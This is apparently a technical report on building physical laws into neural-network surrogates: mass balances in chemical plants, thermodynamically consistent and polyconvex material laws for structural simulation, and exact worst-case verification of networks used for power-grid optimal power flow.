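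Simulated training data contain no leaks, but the equations a surrogate enforces can still be wrong. In the reactor study of Mohammadi and colleagues, the second enforced law is a "total mass balance" that keeps the sum of the three concentrations constant. The concentrations are in moles per litre, and the reaction turns three molecules into one, so this sum should fall. If the reactor consumes 0.5 mol/L of A and 1 mol/L of B, it should produce 0.5 mol/L of C. The stated balance gives 1.5 mol/L, three times the mass the reactants supplied. The team generated its data from the same equations, so the study still shows how well the projection enforces an equation, but no test on those data could have exposed the mistake.

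When the data contradict a law, a network forced to obey the law will have a large error. Iftakher and colleagues demonstrate their inequality constraints by training a network on y = x² for x between 1 and 2 while requiring y ≤ x. At x = 2, the data give 4 but the constraint allows at most 2, so the prediction is off by at least 2. A developer who checked only for constraint violations would find none and miss this error.

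Engineers can guard against a wrong balance by checking it against the training data before enforcing it. Chen and colleagues instead checked the data against the balance, discarding simulations that broke it by more than a small tolerance. This is reasonable when a simulator has failed to converge, but doing the same with measurements from a real plant would throw away the evidence of a leak. Engineers can also add an output ℓ for losses, so that the balance becomes y₁ + y₂ + ℓ = 100. This weakens the constraint, because ℓ can then make up the difference whenever prediction errors leave y₁ + y₂ below 100.

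The plant can also record the imbalance Aŷ − b before correcting it and raise an alarm when it stays large. This works if the network was trained without the projection. Training through the projection doesn't correct the part of the output that the projection removes, so the raw imbalance is not a reliable sign of a fault. To detect leaks, a plant using such a network needs a separate unconstrained model or a direct comparison of its flow meters.

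## Building thermodynamics into material laws for structural simulation

A surrogate model that predicts a material's stress directly can make the simulated material create energy from nothing. If the model instead predicts the stored energy, and a program calculates the stress from the slope of that energy, the material returns exactly the energy put into it, whatever the network's weights. This law needs no correction after the last layer, unlike the balances of a chemical plant. Requiring polyconvexity as well keeps structural simulations stable outside the training range, but can make the model much less accurate within it.

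### What a material law does in a simulation

A material law gives the stress that a deformation produces in a material. In a typical finite-element simulation, the solver estimates how the nodes move, calculates the strain at several points inside each element and passes each strain to the material law. The law returns the stress and the stiffness, which is the slope of stress against strain. If the resulting forces do not balance the loads, the solver uses the stiffness to improve its estimate by Newton's method.

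Ares de Parga, Corneio and colleagues (2026), in *Polyconvex neural-network surrogates with learned paired directional features for anisotropic hyperelastic homogenization*, simulated a test piece with 2,070 points at which the solver evaluates the material law. They raised the load in 20 steps, with four iterations of Newton's method per step, so the solver evaluated the law about 165,000 times. An error in the law affects the simulation of every structure made of that material. Neighbouring points have similar strains, so their errors tend to add up instead of cancelling.

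Learned laws are most useful for materials with an internal structure, such as composites and lattices. In one test on a material full of small holes, simulating the deformation around a hole at each of 2,070 points took 71 minutes. When a network replaced those small simulations, the whole calculation took one to two seconds.

### Energy from a closed loop

Take a flat piece of material with small strains ε₁ and ε₂ in two perpendicular directions. A linear law for its stresses is

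σ₁ = C₁₁ε₁ + C₁₂ε₂  and  σ₂ = C₂₁ε₁ + C₂₂ε₂

The cross-stiffness C₁₂ measures how much a strain in direction 2 adds to the stress in direction 1, and C₂₁ measures the reverse. In an elastic material the two are equal. If a network predicts the two stresses as separate outputs, nothing constrains these stiffnesses to be exactly equal.

Suppose someone stretches the material by a strain *a* in each direction in turn, then releases the directions in the same order. The work per unit volume is the stress times the change in strain, summed along this path.

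| Step | Work put in |
|---|---|
| Stretch direction 1 | ½C₁₁a² |
| Stretch direction 2 | C₂₁a² + ½C₂₂a² |
| Release direction 1 | −½C₁₁a² − C₁₂a² |
| Release direction 2 | −½C₂₂a² |

The material has returned to its original shape, so the total work should be zero, but it is (C₂₁ − C₁₂)a². If C₁₂ is 51 GPa, C₂₁ is 50 GPa and a is 0.001, the total is −1,000 joules per cubic metre, which means the material gives back 1,000 J/m³ more than it receives in every cycle. If the loop runs in the opposite direction, the material absorbs the same amount.

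The usual test error would hardly reveal this. These cross-stiffnesses are typical of aluminium. Stretching aluminium by 0.001 in both directions produces a stress of about 150 MPa, and the mismatch changes that stress by only 1 MPa. But the aluminium stores only about 150,000 J/m³ at that point, so a simulated vibration that followed the loop could gain another 150,000 J/m³ in 150 cycles. If the vibration followed the loop in the opposite direction, the false energy loss would look like damping, and an engineer might conclude that a dangerous vibration will die out.

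### Learning the energy instead of the stress

The remedy is a network with a single output, the stored energy ψ per unit of volume. A program differentiates it to get the stresses:

σ₁ = ∂ψ/∂ε₁  and  σ₂ = ∂ψ/∂ε₂

The cross-stiffnesses are now equal because both are the second derivative ∂²ψ/∂ε₁∂ε₂, and the order of differentiation does not matter for a smooth function. The work around any closed loop is zero because it equals ψ at the end minus ψ at the start. Both properties are hard constraints, so even an untrained network satisfies them.

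Training does not require energy measurements, because the loss can compare the network's derivatives with known stresses. Ares de Parga and colleagues still added known energies to the loss, with a smaller weight. They also checked numerically that the stresses predicted by their trained networks did no net work around a closed strain cycle.

Ares de Parga and colleagues also tested reduced simulations, which apply the true material law to a small selection of the elements around a hole. These simulations approximate the balance of forces and the average stress separately, so the stress they return is not guaranteed to be the derivative of any stored energy, even though they keep the original physics.

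### Rotating a part without straining it

Rotating a part does not strain it, so the stored energy must not change. The deformation gradient F is a matrix that maps each short line in the original material to the corresponding line in the deformed material. If a part rotates by 10° without deforming, the diagonal entries of F in the plane of rotation fall from 1 to 0.985. A law that took these entries minus 1 as the strains would wrongly predict 1.5% compression.

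The matrix C = FᵀF avoids this error. A rotation Q changes F to QF, and

(QF)ᵀ(QF) = FᵀQᵀQF = FᵀF

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. A network that receives only C, or quantities calculated from it, cannot respond to a rotation.

Enforcing rotation independence exactly can reduce accuracy, however. Klein, Fernández and colleagues (2021), in *Polyconvex anisotropic hyperelasticity with neural networks*, compared two networks on simulated lattices of small beams. One used rotation-independent inputs. The other received the deformation gradient F and learned from rotated copies of the data, so it was only approximately independent of rotation. The second network reproduced the lattices' behavior very well, while the first did poorly for several kinds of deformation. Ares de Parga and colleagues attribute the difference to the first network's inputs, which did not distinguish some deformations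 that the lattice responds to differently.

### Why the solver needs the right curvature

A material law can conserve energy and be unaffected by rotations but still be unusable. Suppose a bar stores 1, 5 and 6 kJ/m³ at strains of 1%, 2% and 3%. If half of the bar stretches by 1% and the other half by 3%, it is as long as if it had stretched evenly by 2%, but it stores an average of 3.5 kJ/m³ instead of 5. The bar can therefore lower its energy by splitting into bands of different strain. In a simulation, the width of these bands depends on the element size, so refining the mesh changes the answer, and Newton's method may not converge.

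In two or three dimensions, two bands fit together along a flat boundary only if their deformation gradients differ by a matrix a⊗b, whose entries are aᵢbⱼ. The vector b is perpendicular to the boundary. To prevent such splitting, the energy must not curve downwards along any of these directions:

d²ψ(F + t a⊗b)/dt² ≥ 0

This condition is called ellipticity. It also ensures that waves in the material have real speeds.

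Klein, Ortigosa and colleagues (2026), in *On limitations of polyconvexity*, call ellipticity practically impossible to build into a law directly. Making ψ convex in F, so that it never curves downwards, would be simple but wrong. In two dimensions, rotating a part by 180° changes F from I to −I and leaves the energy at zero. The midpoint of these matrices is F = 0, which describes material crushed to nothing. Convexity would require the energy there to be zero or less, but it should be infinite.

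In the 1970s, the mathematician John Ball found a way round this. An energy is polyconvex if it can be written as

ψ(F) = P(F, cof F, det F)

where P is convex, cof F describes how areas change and det F how volumes change. In two dimensions, F and det F are enough. The 180° turn is then harmless, because both ends have a determinant of 1 and the point halfway between them is F = 0 with a determinant of 1. No real deformation has that combination, so P can be zero there.

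Polyconvexity implies ellipticity. In two dimensions,

det(F + tH) = det F + t(cof F : H) + t² det H

where the colon means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. For H = a⊗b, det H is zero, so the determinant changes in a straight line as t grows. All the arguments of P then move along a straight line, and a convex function never curves downwards along one.

If the energy also grows fast enough at extreme deformations, polyconvexity guarantees that at least one shape has the lowest total energy. There may be several such shapes, so a simulated column can still buckle. Polyconvexity is not a law of nature, however. Klein, Ortigosa and colleagues stress that it has no immediate physical meaning and that engineers use it because it secures ellipticity.

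### Networks that can only be convex

An input-convex network has non-negative weights after its first layer, and activations that are convex and never decrease. The reason this works is clearest for a function h passed through an activation g. The second derivative of the result is

g″(h)·(h′)² + g′(h)·h″

If g is convex and never decreases, and h is convex, both terms are at least zero. *Hyperreduction accelerates finite element model updating for the discovery of neural materials* (2026) applies this rule layer by layer to prove that its network is polyconvex. When the inputs are nonlinear functions of F, the first layer also needs non-negative weights, and each input must be convex in F, cof F and det F. Such networks can represent only convex functions, which is the aim here, although it was a drawback for fire resistance.

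Ares de Parga and colleagues meet two further conditions by adding terms to the energy. A multiple of det F − 1 cancels any stress in the undeformed material, and a term with −log(det F) makes the energy grow without bound as the volume approaches zero. Both terms preserve polyconvexity.

Klein, Fernández and colleagues were the first to build polyconvex neural networks. In *A new family of Constitutive Artificial Neural Networks towards automated model discovery*, Linka and Kuhl (2022) obtained the same guarantees with a different kind of network, which combines terms from well-known material laws. Most of its weights become zero during training, leaving a short formula whose constants have a physical meaning, so an engineer can inspect it.

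### Solvers with and without the constraint

Ares de Parga and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of polyconvexity. They trained polyconvex and unconstrained networks on simulations of two small cells of the same plastic-like material, one with four holes and one with a single slanted hole. Both kinds of network predicted a stored energy from rotation-independent inputs, but only the polyconvex ones restricted the energy's curvature.

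| Test | Polyconvex network | Unconstrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Stress error, four holes | 0.0445% | 0.0073% |
| Stress error, one hole | 0.62% | 0.0052% |
| Displacement error, stretched test piece | 0.41% | 0.0022% |
| Newton rounds per load step, stretched test piece | 4 | 4 |
| Highest pressure reached, horizontal compression | 500 MPa (end of test) | 225 MPa |
| Highest pressure reached, vertical compression | 500 MPa (end of test) | 200 MPa |

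For the single hole, polyconvexity made the stress error about 120 times larger, although the resulting 0.6% error is small enough for most design work. Widening the polyconvex network to about 25,000 weights changed its error by less than 3%, and an unconstrained network with only 981 weights was still at least 75 times more accurate. The likely cause is that the learned part of the energy can never fall when all its inputs rise, even if the real material stores less energy.

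The stretched test piece stayed within the training range, where the solver converged equally fast with both networks, so the constraint brought no benefit. The compression test deliberately went beyond that range. It loaded a square block between rigid walls in steps of 25 MPa. With the polyconvex network, the solver needed four to nine iterations per step and reached 500 MPa. With the unconstrained network, it failed to converge within 50 iterations at a pressure below 250 MPa. In that network's last successful step, the energy had begun to curve downwards at one or two of the block's 384 calculation points.

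This is good evidence that the constraints keep a solver running, but not that the answers are right, because the team did not compare the compressed block with a detailed simulation of the holes. The unconstrained network was still more accurate than the constrained one for strains up to twice the size of the training range. A material with holes may also become truly unstable when compressed. In that case, a solver that stops gives the engineer a warning, while one using a polyconvex law continues to a smooth and possibly wrong result. The test also does not isolate the effect of polyconvexity, because the unconstrained network also lacked the term that makes the energy infinite at zero volume. The team notes that this term could have been added to such a network.

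### Real behaviour that polyconvexity excludes

Polyconvexity is a stricter condition than ellipticity, and it must hold for all deformations, including ones no part will ever undergo. Klein, Ortigosa and colleagues give the example of a rubber-like formula that is not polyconvex. They prove that it remains elliptic when a sheet is stretched by up to 50% in two directions at once, and calculate that the actual limit is about 110%. The formula would be safe for a seal that never stretches by more than 30%, but no polyconvex network could represent it exactly.

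The usual networks cannot represent every polyconvex energy, because requiring convex inputs and non-negative weights excludes some of these energies. For some internal structures, such as fibres in a hexagonal pattern, nobody has found a complete set of suitable inputs.

The team tested the practical effect on a material made of alternating soft and stiff layers. When the stiff layers were 1.5 times as stiff as the soft ones, the polyconvex network predicted the stresses very well. At a ratio of 10, its predictions were visibly off, while an unconstrained network remained accurate. In simulations of hollow cylinders that deformed strongly and buckled, the unconstrained network caused no numerical problems and closely matched the exact law. The polyconvex network's displacement errors were mostly moderate.

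The training data explain why these cylinders seem to contradict the compression test. The layered material's data covered a wide range of deformations, and the team had removed every point where the material was not elliptic. The unconstrained network learned ellipticity from those data. Engineers who can sample all the deformations a part will undergo may therefore not need the constraint, though they would have to check that the part stays within the sampled range.

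#### Tests on measured rubbers

Klein, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks meet hyperelasticity*, keep the rule that the energy never falls as its inputs rise, but drop the rule that it must be convex in them. The inputs are I₁, the sum of the squared stretches in three perpendicular directions, and I₂, the corresponding sum for areas. The relaxed network no longer guarantees ellipticity, but it does guarantee the Baker–Ericksen inequalities, which require the larger stress to act in the direction of the larger stretch.

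The test data came from real materials, including a polymer 3D-printed for the study in three grades of hardness. The polyconvex network matched the softest grade but not the two harder ones, whose stress curves bend sharply. Increasing each layer from 8 units to 64 did not improve the fit. The relaxed network fitted all three grades almost perfectly.

The networks ranked differently when tested beyond the range of the training data. The team trained them on Ecoflex, a soft silicone, at stretches of up to five times its original length and tested them at up to seven times. The polyconvex network remained close to the measurements, but most versions of the relaxed network predicted that the stress would drop as the silicone stretched further, which is not plausible. A soft constraint that penalized downward curvature made the relaxed network about as good as the polyconvex one. However, the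 same penalty worsened the fit to the training data for a printed polymer with a sharply bent stress curve.

The relaxed network also ran stably in three-dimensional finite-element simulations, despite being trained only on data from stretching in one direction. Stability again did not ensure accuracy, as all the networks trained on the same kind of test for a synthetic rubber tended to overestimate its stress in shear and in two-directional stretching. A simulated part would then deform less than the real one under a given load, which is unsafe if the part needs clearance.

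Another relaxation makes the energy convex in the strain E = ½(C − I). Ares de Parga and colleagues use the simple energy μE:E to show that this does not guarantee ellipticity. If a sheet is squeezed equally in both directions to a fraction λ of its original size, the energy's curvature in one direction is μ(3λ² − 1), which becomes negative below λ = 0.58. Few metal parts would be compressed that far, but a foam might be.

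### Materials that turn energy into heat

Under a purely elastic law, a material returns all the energy it stores, but real rubber loses some of it. Klein, Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that two of their rubbers soften markedly with use, which their networks cannot represent. Metals that yield and concrete that cracks also turn work into heat or damage. For these materials, the law has to satisfy the inequality given at the start of the report, σ·ε̇ − ψ̇ ≥ 0, without fixing the left side at zero.

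The stored energy now depends on the strain ε and on an internal variable α that records what the material has undergone, such as its permanent strain. Inserting the rate of change of ψ(ε, α) into the inequality gives

(σ − ∂ψ/∂ε)·ε̇ + X·α̇ ≥ 0, with X = −∂ψ/∂α

In the standard argument, someone could strain the material at any rate in either direction, so the bracket must be zero. Otherwise some ε̇ would make the sum negative. The stress is therefore still the slope of the stored energy, and what remains is

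X·α̇ ≥ 0

The left side is the power lost per unit volume. Dividing it by the absolute temperature gives the rate of entropy production, which cannot be negative under the second law of thermodynamics.

A second network can enforce this. It represents a dissipation potential ω(X), and its slope determines how fast the internal variable changes, α̇ = ∂ω/∂X. Suppose ω is convex, never negative and zero at X = 0. A convex curve lies above each of its tangents, so at zero

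0 = ω(0) ≥ ω(X) − X·∂ω/∂X

and therefore X·α̇ ≥ ω(X) ≥ 0. A spring in series with a damper is the simplest case. With ψ = ½E(ε − α)², X equals the stress σ, and ω = σ²/(2η) gives α̇ = σ/η. At a stress of 1 MPa and a viscosity η of 100 MPa·s, the material loses σ²/η = 10,000 watts per cubic metre. The loss is positive whether the stress pulls or pushes.

*Inelastic Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) uses such a potential and points out that convexity is again a stricter condition than thermodynamics requires, because X·∂ω/∂X is positive whenever ω rises as X moves away from zero, even if the curve is concave in places. *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains* (2025) therefore also uses networks that only have to be monotonic, similar to the relaxed energy for rubber.

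#### Other ways to keep dissipation positive

Since at least 2020, researchers have built the first two laws of thermodynamics into neural networks that model yielding materials. In *Thermodynamics-based Artificial Neural Networks for constitutive modeling*, Masi, Stefanou and colleagues (2020) obtained the required quantities by differentiating a network with respect to its inputs, and applied the method to materials that harden or soften as they yield.

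Some networks contain ordinary material laws instead of replacing them. The network distributes the overall strain among several small material models, then combines their stresses using weights wⱼ. *On architectural choices for interpretability and thermodynamic consistency* (2026) shows that with a suitable architecture the total dissipation is

D = Σⱼ wⱼDⱼ

If no weight is negative and each material model has dissipation Dⱼ ≥ 0, the weighted sum cannot be negative. Architectures that weight each stress component differently do not produce such a sum, because dissipation is a single number and cannot be split by stress component. Only one of the architectures compared satisfied both the dissipation condition and energy consistency.

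*A Physics-Informed Data-Driven Discovery for Constitutive Modeling* (2025), which models soft materials under repeated loading, uses only a soft constraint, a penalty on negative dissipation. Even models with hard constraints can leave a condition unproven. *A Physics-Augmented Machine Learning Constitutive Model for Damage in Solids* (2025) satisfies the thermodynamic inequality by construction, but it checks that the stored energy is never negative only numerically, on the available data. Ares de Parga and colleagues proved that the stored energy is never negative in their elastic networks, using a bound that covers every deformation.

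#### Measured data and commercial codes

Learned laws for yielding materials already run in commercial software. *Machine Learning-Accelerated Time Integration of Plasticity Models* (2026) put a network into Abaqus, a widely used finite-element program, and simulated 100 load cycles on a part with a hole. Even when the solver took only one step per half-cycle, the stresses near the hole stayed close to those from the reference law, which was a formula rather than measured data.

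There is less evidence from measured materials. *A Convex Route to Thermoelasticity* (2026) fitted a network to pig tissue tested at several temperatures and reproduced its softening with heat, though only qualitatively. *A generalized dual potential for inelastic Constitutive Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trained on both artificial and experimental data. For materials that yield differently in different directions, *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains* used artificial data because good measurements are scarce. Laboratories usually record the force on a specimen and its displacement, whereas these networks train on stress and stretch at a point. When the specimen deforms unevenly, converting force and displacement into stress and stretch requires a simulation, which itself needs a material law.

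## Calculating the worst violation a network can commit on a power grid

A power grid has hundreds of limits on its lines, generators and voltages, and building all of them into a neural network is much harder than building energy conservation into a material law. Engineers can instead take a trained network and calculate the largest violation it could cause for any demand in a stated range. The calculation can be exact if the network consists of ReLU units and the grid model is linear. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method for networks that control power stations. On a grid with 118 connection points, the worst line overload in 100,000 sampled cases averaged 16 MW across five trained networks, while the worst possible overload averaged 511 MW. Later work covers larger grids and the full alternating-current equations, but with much looser bounds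 on the worst violation.

### Meeting demand at the lowest cost

A grid operator has to decide how much each power station produces. Optimal power flow is the problem of meeting demand at the lowest cost while keeping every generator and line within its limits. In its simplest form, an optimiser chooses the outputs gᵢ to

minimise Σ cᵢgᵢ subject to Σ gᵢ = Σ dⱼ, aᵢ ≤ gᵢ ≤ bᵢ and |fₖ| ≤ Fₖ

Here cᵢ is the cost of generator i's power, aᵢ and bᵢ are the limits on its output, and dⱼ is the demand at bus j (a connection point). The flow fₖ on line k must not exceed Fₖ. This version, the DC approximation, assumes constant voltage magnitudes, which makes every flow a linear function of outputs and demands. The full AC version also calculates the voltages, and its flows are nonlinear.

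Suppose a cheap power station supplies a town through a line that can carry 100 MW, and the town has an expensive station of its own. If the town needs d MW, the cheapest solution is to use the line up to its limit and have the expensive station produce the remaining max(0, d − 100) MW.

A line that carries current above its limit heats up and sags. If it touches a tree or its protection disconnects it, its power shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. In August 2003, a cascade that began with lines sagging into trees in Ohio left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, warn that even rare predictions that break such limits could be catastrophic.

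Operators want a network because they have to solve the problem repeatedly, for many scenarios, as demand and wind change. A standard solver's running time is also unpredictable. *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a 2,000-bus model of Texas, one took 24 seconds at normal demand and 83 seconds after demand rose by less than 10%. A network typically produces a solution in milliseconds.

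### Why samples miss the worst case

On a large grid, the worst possible violation can be far larger than the worst one found in a set of samples, because random samples rarely reach the extremes. Suppose 99 equal loads vary independently between 60% and 100% of their maximum. Their total averages 80% of its maximum with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points, so nearly all of 100,000 samples would fall between 75% and 85%. None would come close to the peak, when all the loads are high at once.

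### An exact check for ReLU units

Suppose the town's demand lies between 90 and 150 MW, and a network with a single ReLU unit controls the expensive station:

x = 1.25d − 135 and y = max(0, x)

The network switches the station on at 108 MW instead of 100. The line carries d − y, so its overload is v = d − y − 100. Testing the network in steps of 10 MW from 90 to 150 MW gives a largest overload of 7.5 MW and an average of 2.1 MW.

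Finding the worst case requires a description of the unit that an optimiser can handle, ideally one with only linear inequalities. The function max(0, x) is not linear, but it consists of two linear pieces, and a yes-or-no variable z can select between them. Over the stated demands, x lies between L = −22.5 and U = 52.5. The unit then satisfies

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x − L(1 − z), y ≤ Uz

If z = 0, the last inequality gives y ≤ 0, so y must be 0, and y ≥ x requires x ≤ 0. The third inequality becomes 0 ≤ x − L, which always holds. If z = 1, the third inequality gives y ≤ x, so y must equal x, and y ≥ 0 requires x ≥ 0. The last inequality becomes y ≤ U, which also always holds. The four inequalities therefore reproduce max(0, x) exactly.

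The optimiser can now maximise v for each value of z:

- With z = 0, demand is at most 108 MW and v = d − 100, which is at most 8.
- With z = 1, demand is at least 108 MW and v = d − (1.25d − 135) − 100 = 35 − 0.25d, which is also at most 8.

The largest overload that any demand in the range can cause on the line is 8 MW, which occurs at a demand of 108 MW. The calculation gives an engineer both a guaranteed limit on the violation and the input that causes the worst one.

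*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) used this kind of formulation to check image classifiers. A larger network with 150 units has 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of z, or about 10⁴⁵, which is too many to try. Solvers avoid most of them by first letting each z take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem linear and easy to solve, and its answer is an upper limit on the violation. If the limit for a group of combinations is below a violation the solver has already found, the solver can discard the whole group.

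When z is fractional, the inequalities allow y to be as high as U(x − L)/(U − L). At x = 0, where the true output is 0, that is 15.75 MW. Narrower bounds L and U reduce this error, and a unit whose x never changes sign needs no z. The problem is still NP-complete for ReLU networks, as *E-Globe* (2026) notes, so no known method is fast in every case.

### The results for seven grids

Venzke and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 50 units on seven grids, using the DC approximation. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The table gives their results in megawatts, averaged over five networks per grid.

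| Buses | Total demand at full load | Average line overload | Worst overload in samples | Worst possible overload | Worst generator violation in samples | Worst possible generator violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 315 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 283 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 39 | 6,254 | 1.02 | 37.2 | 120.0 | 51.9 | 270.6 |
| 57 | 1,251 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 23.7 |
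| 118 | 4,242 | 1.35 | 15.6 | 510.8 | 149.4 | 997.8 |
| 162 | 7,239 | 2.07 | 180.0 | 974.1 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 |
| 300 | 23,526 | 96.13 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 |

For generators, the worst possible violation was 1.1 times as large as the worst sampled one on the smallest grid and 7.7 times as large on the largest, as expected if samples miss more of the extremes as the number of loads grows. On the 57-bus grid, the check showed that no demand in the region could overload a line. The program spent 3.4 minutes tightening the bounds, and the check then took an average of 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

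Many of the worst violations came from the way the networks satisfied the power balance. They predicted the output of every generator except one, and a program calculated that one from the balance, as in the completion method for chemical plants. Total generation therefore always matched demand, but the last generator's output included the errors of all the others. It had the worst generator violation in 18 of the 35 networks, and in 24 of the 35 the worst line overload was on a line connected directly to it.

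The worst cases lay at the edge of the demand region, so a simple remedy may be to train a network on a wider range of demands than it will face in use. For three of the grids, checking the same networks on loads between 68% and 92%, instead of between 60% and 100%, cut every worst-case figure to less than a fifth of its original value.

To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed z for any unit that never changed state in the samples, which was more than half of the units. Such a unit could still change state at an unsampled demand, so the guarantee behind these figures strictly holds only where those units behave as they did in the samples. The figures may also be too pessimistic, because the region includes demands that would rarely occur, such as one town at 60% while its neighbour is at 100%. The method accepts any linear restriction on demand, so an engineer who knows how loads vary together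 could exclude such cases.

### Training against the worst case

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis used the power-flow problem's Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions to reduce the worst-case violation. A solution satisfies these conditions exactly when it is the cheapest one permitted. Each limit has a multiplier, roughly the saving from relaxing that limit by one megawatt, which must be zero unless the output or flow is at the limit. The researchers added violations of the conditions to the loss and used a second set of layers to predict the multipliers. Checking the conditions requires no solved examples, so training could include 50,000 demands without known answers.

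The worst possible overload fell from 146 to 54 MW on a 39-bus grid, from 252 to 95 MW on a 118-bus grid, and from 1,224 to 475 MW on a 162-bus grid. A simpler exponential penalty on generator limits controlled the generators about as well but left larger overloads of 87, 114 and 657 MW, respectively. None of these soft constraints eliminated the violations.

The worst violation can fall while the average violation rises. On the 118-bus grid, the full set of conditions reduced the worst possible generator violation from 572 to 209 MW but raised the average from 0.66 to 3.01 MW. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis had chosen the penalty weights to minimise the worst case.

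Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, added a guaranteed upper bound on the worst violation to the loss, so that training can lower it. The exact check is too slow to repeat throughout training, so they computed the bound with CROWN, which is from the same family as the method that bounds equation residuals in flow models.

### The full equations of alternating current

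Giraud and colleagues also replaced the DC approximation with the full AC equations. A voltage then has two components, vʳ and vⁱ, and so does a current. The currents are linear in the voltages, but the power at a bus is

p = vʳiʳ + vⁱiⁱ

These products do not fit into a linear check, so the team enclosed them between linear limits. If x is at least a and y is at least c, then (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0, which gives

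xy ≥ ay + cx − ac

Three similar inequalities use the other ends of the ranges. If the voltage is between 0.9 and 1.1 and the current is between 0 and 2, the inequalities place their product between 0.9 and 1.1 when both equal 1. If the current is also between 0.9 and 1.1, the product must lie between 0.99 and 1.01. Because narrower ranges give tighter bounds, training starts by penalising the worst voltages and line currents and adds the generators later, when the ranges are narrower.

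The table shows violations of the generators' active power limits by networks that predict the voltage at every bus. One unit is normally 100 MW.

| Buses | Worst in tests, ordinary training | Worst in tests, worst-case training | Proven ceiling, ordinary training | Proven ceiling, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
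| 300 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

Giraud and colleagues conclude that their training reduced worst-case violations by one to two orders of magnitude, but they demonstrated this only for the ceilings. The true worst case lies between the test result and the ceiling. On the 793-bus grid, the ceiling fell from 3,820 to 4.66 while the test result hardly changed, so the network may have become easier to bound without becoming much safer. The original ceiling equals 382,000 MW, on a grid with a demand of about 13,000 MW. The team attributes such large values mainly to loose limits and to stopping the calculation after 100 to 300 seconds.

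An operator still benefits from a low ceiling, whatever lowered it. On the 57-bus grid, the ceiling on line overloads fell from 10.96 to zero. On the 793-bus grid, the ceiling on voltage violations fell from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times, which is still too high for a grid that normally allows voltages to deviate by about 0.1 times the nominal value.

The ceilings also leave out the power balance at individual buses. The predicted voltages imply a demand at each bus that does not quite match the actual demand. On the 793-bus grid, the average match per load was 89.5% after ordinary training and 84.9% after worst-case training. The real grid would therefore settle at voltages different from the predicted ones, so its line flows would differ from those in the proof.

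The team's second type of network predicts only generator settings, and a power-flow solver calculates the rest. This satisfies the balance exactly, but it is only 40 to 140 times faster than solving the whole problem, compared with 6,780 to 60,397 times for the voltage networks. CROWN cannot bound the line flows here because they come from an iterative solver instead of a formula.

A related method finds a violation that is certainly possible instead of an upper limit on violations. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that decide which lines to switch off to prevent wildfires. It searches for the conditions in which these decisions would cut off the most customers, even after the operator has adjusted the generators as well as possible. Its simplified equations give the operator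 more freedom than a real grid would, so the result understates the damage and can show that a network is dangerous but not that it is safe. In tests on networks with up to 9.6 million weights, the result always exceeded the worst case found by random sampling.

### Newer verifiers and built-in limits

Several groups are working on faster verification. Eight teams entered the 2025 round of an annual competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. E-Globe tightens the upper and lower bounds on the worst case together, so a user can stop once the bounds are close enough. For DC networks, *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) tested how far a network's cost can be from the optimum on grids of up to 1,354 buses, with a six-hour limit per problem.

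Other developers correct the prediction so that it satisfies the limits. In *Optimization Learning*, Van Hentenryck (2025) describes networks with repair layers that return permitted solutions by design. *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) corrects predictions for small, scattered generators under nonlinear flow equations, using a projection that repeatedly halves an interval.

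Goertzen, Bae and Azizan (2026), in *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening*, adapted HardNet++, the method of damped corrections described earlier, to a 118-bus AC grid. At each step, their program ignores line limits that are far from being reached, which leaves an average of 21.5 of the 372 limits to handle. After 100 steps, the cost was 0.18% above the solver's. Small violations remained, and the proof that they shrink towards zero assumes conditions that AC power flow does not generally satisfy. The program selects one set of limits for each batch of demands, so its answer for one demand can depend on the others in the batch.

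The method took 6.1 milliseconds per demand, compared with 11.4 seconds for the solver Ipopt. This comparison overstates the network's speed advantage because the network processed 200 demands at once on a GPU, while the solver handled them one by one on two processor cores. In another study, Ipopt needed only about 0.56 seconds for a 500-bus grid.

That study, *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow* by Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026), tested a released version of GridSFM, a network trained on 54 grids. After the network was trained further on 100 solved cases from a synthetic Texas grid, the median cost of its predictions was within 0.44% of the optimum. But 24.1% of its predictions overloaded at least one line, and the largest power imbalance at any bus was typically 89 MW. On a synthetic South Carolina grid, every prediction overloaded a line. Cost is a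 poor measure of quality here because breaking a limit often saves money. For example, predictions from one version of the 118-bus network by Goertzen, Bae and Azizan were 2.94% cheaper than the solver's solution because they violated the constraints.

Kemabonta and colleagues did not test the extra projection step that Bhan and colleagues offer for GridSFM. On a 10,000-bus grid, this step gave permitted solutions that cost 0.57% more than the optimum. Bhan and colleagues prove that the projection has a unique result if the prediction is close enough to the optimum. They also explain that a network alone may not suffice because the permitted solutions can form separate regions, and the best one can jump between regions as demand changes. A network's output changes continuously, so it has to cross the forbidden gap to follow such a jump.

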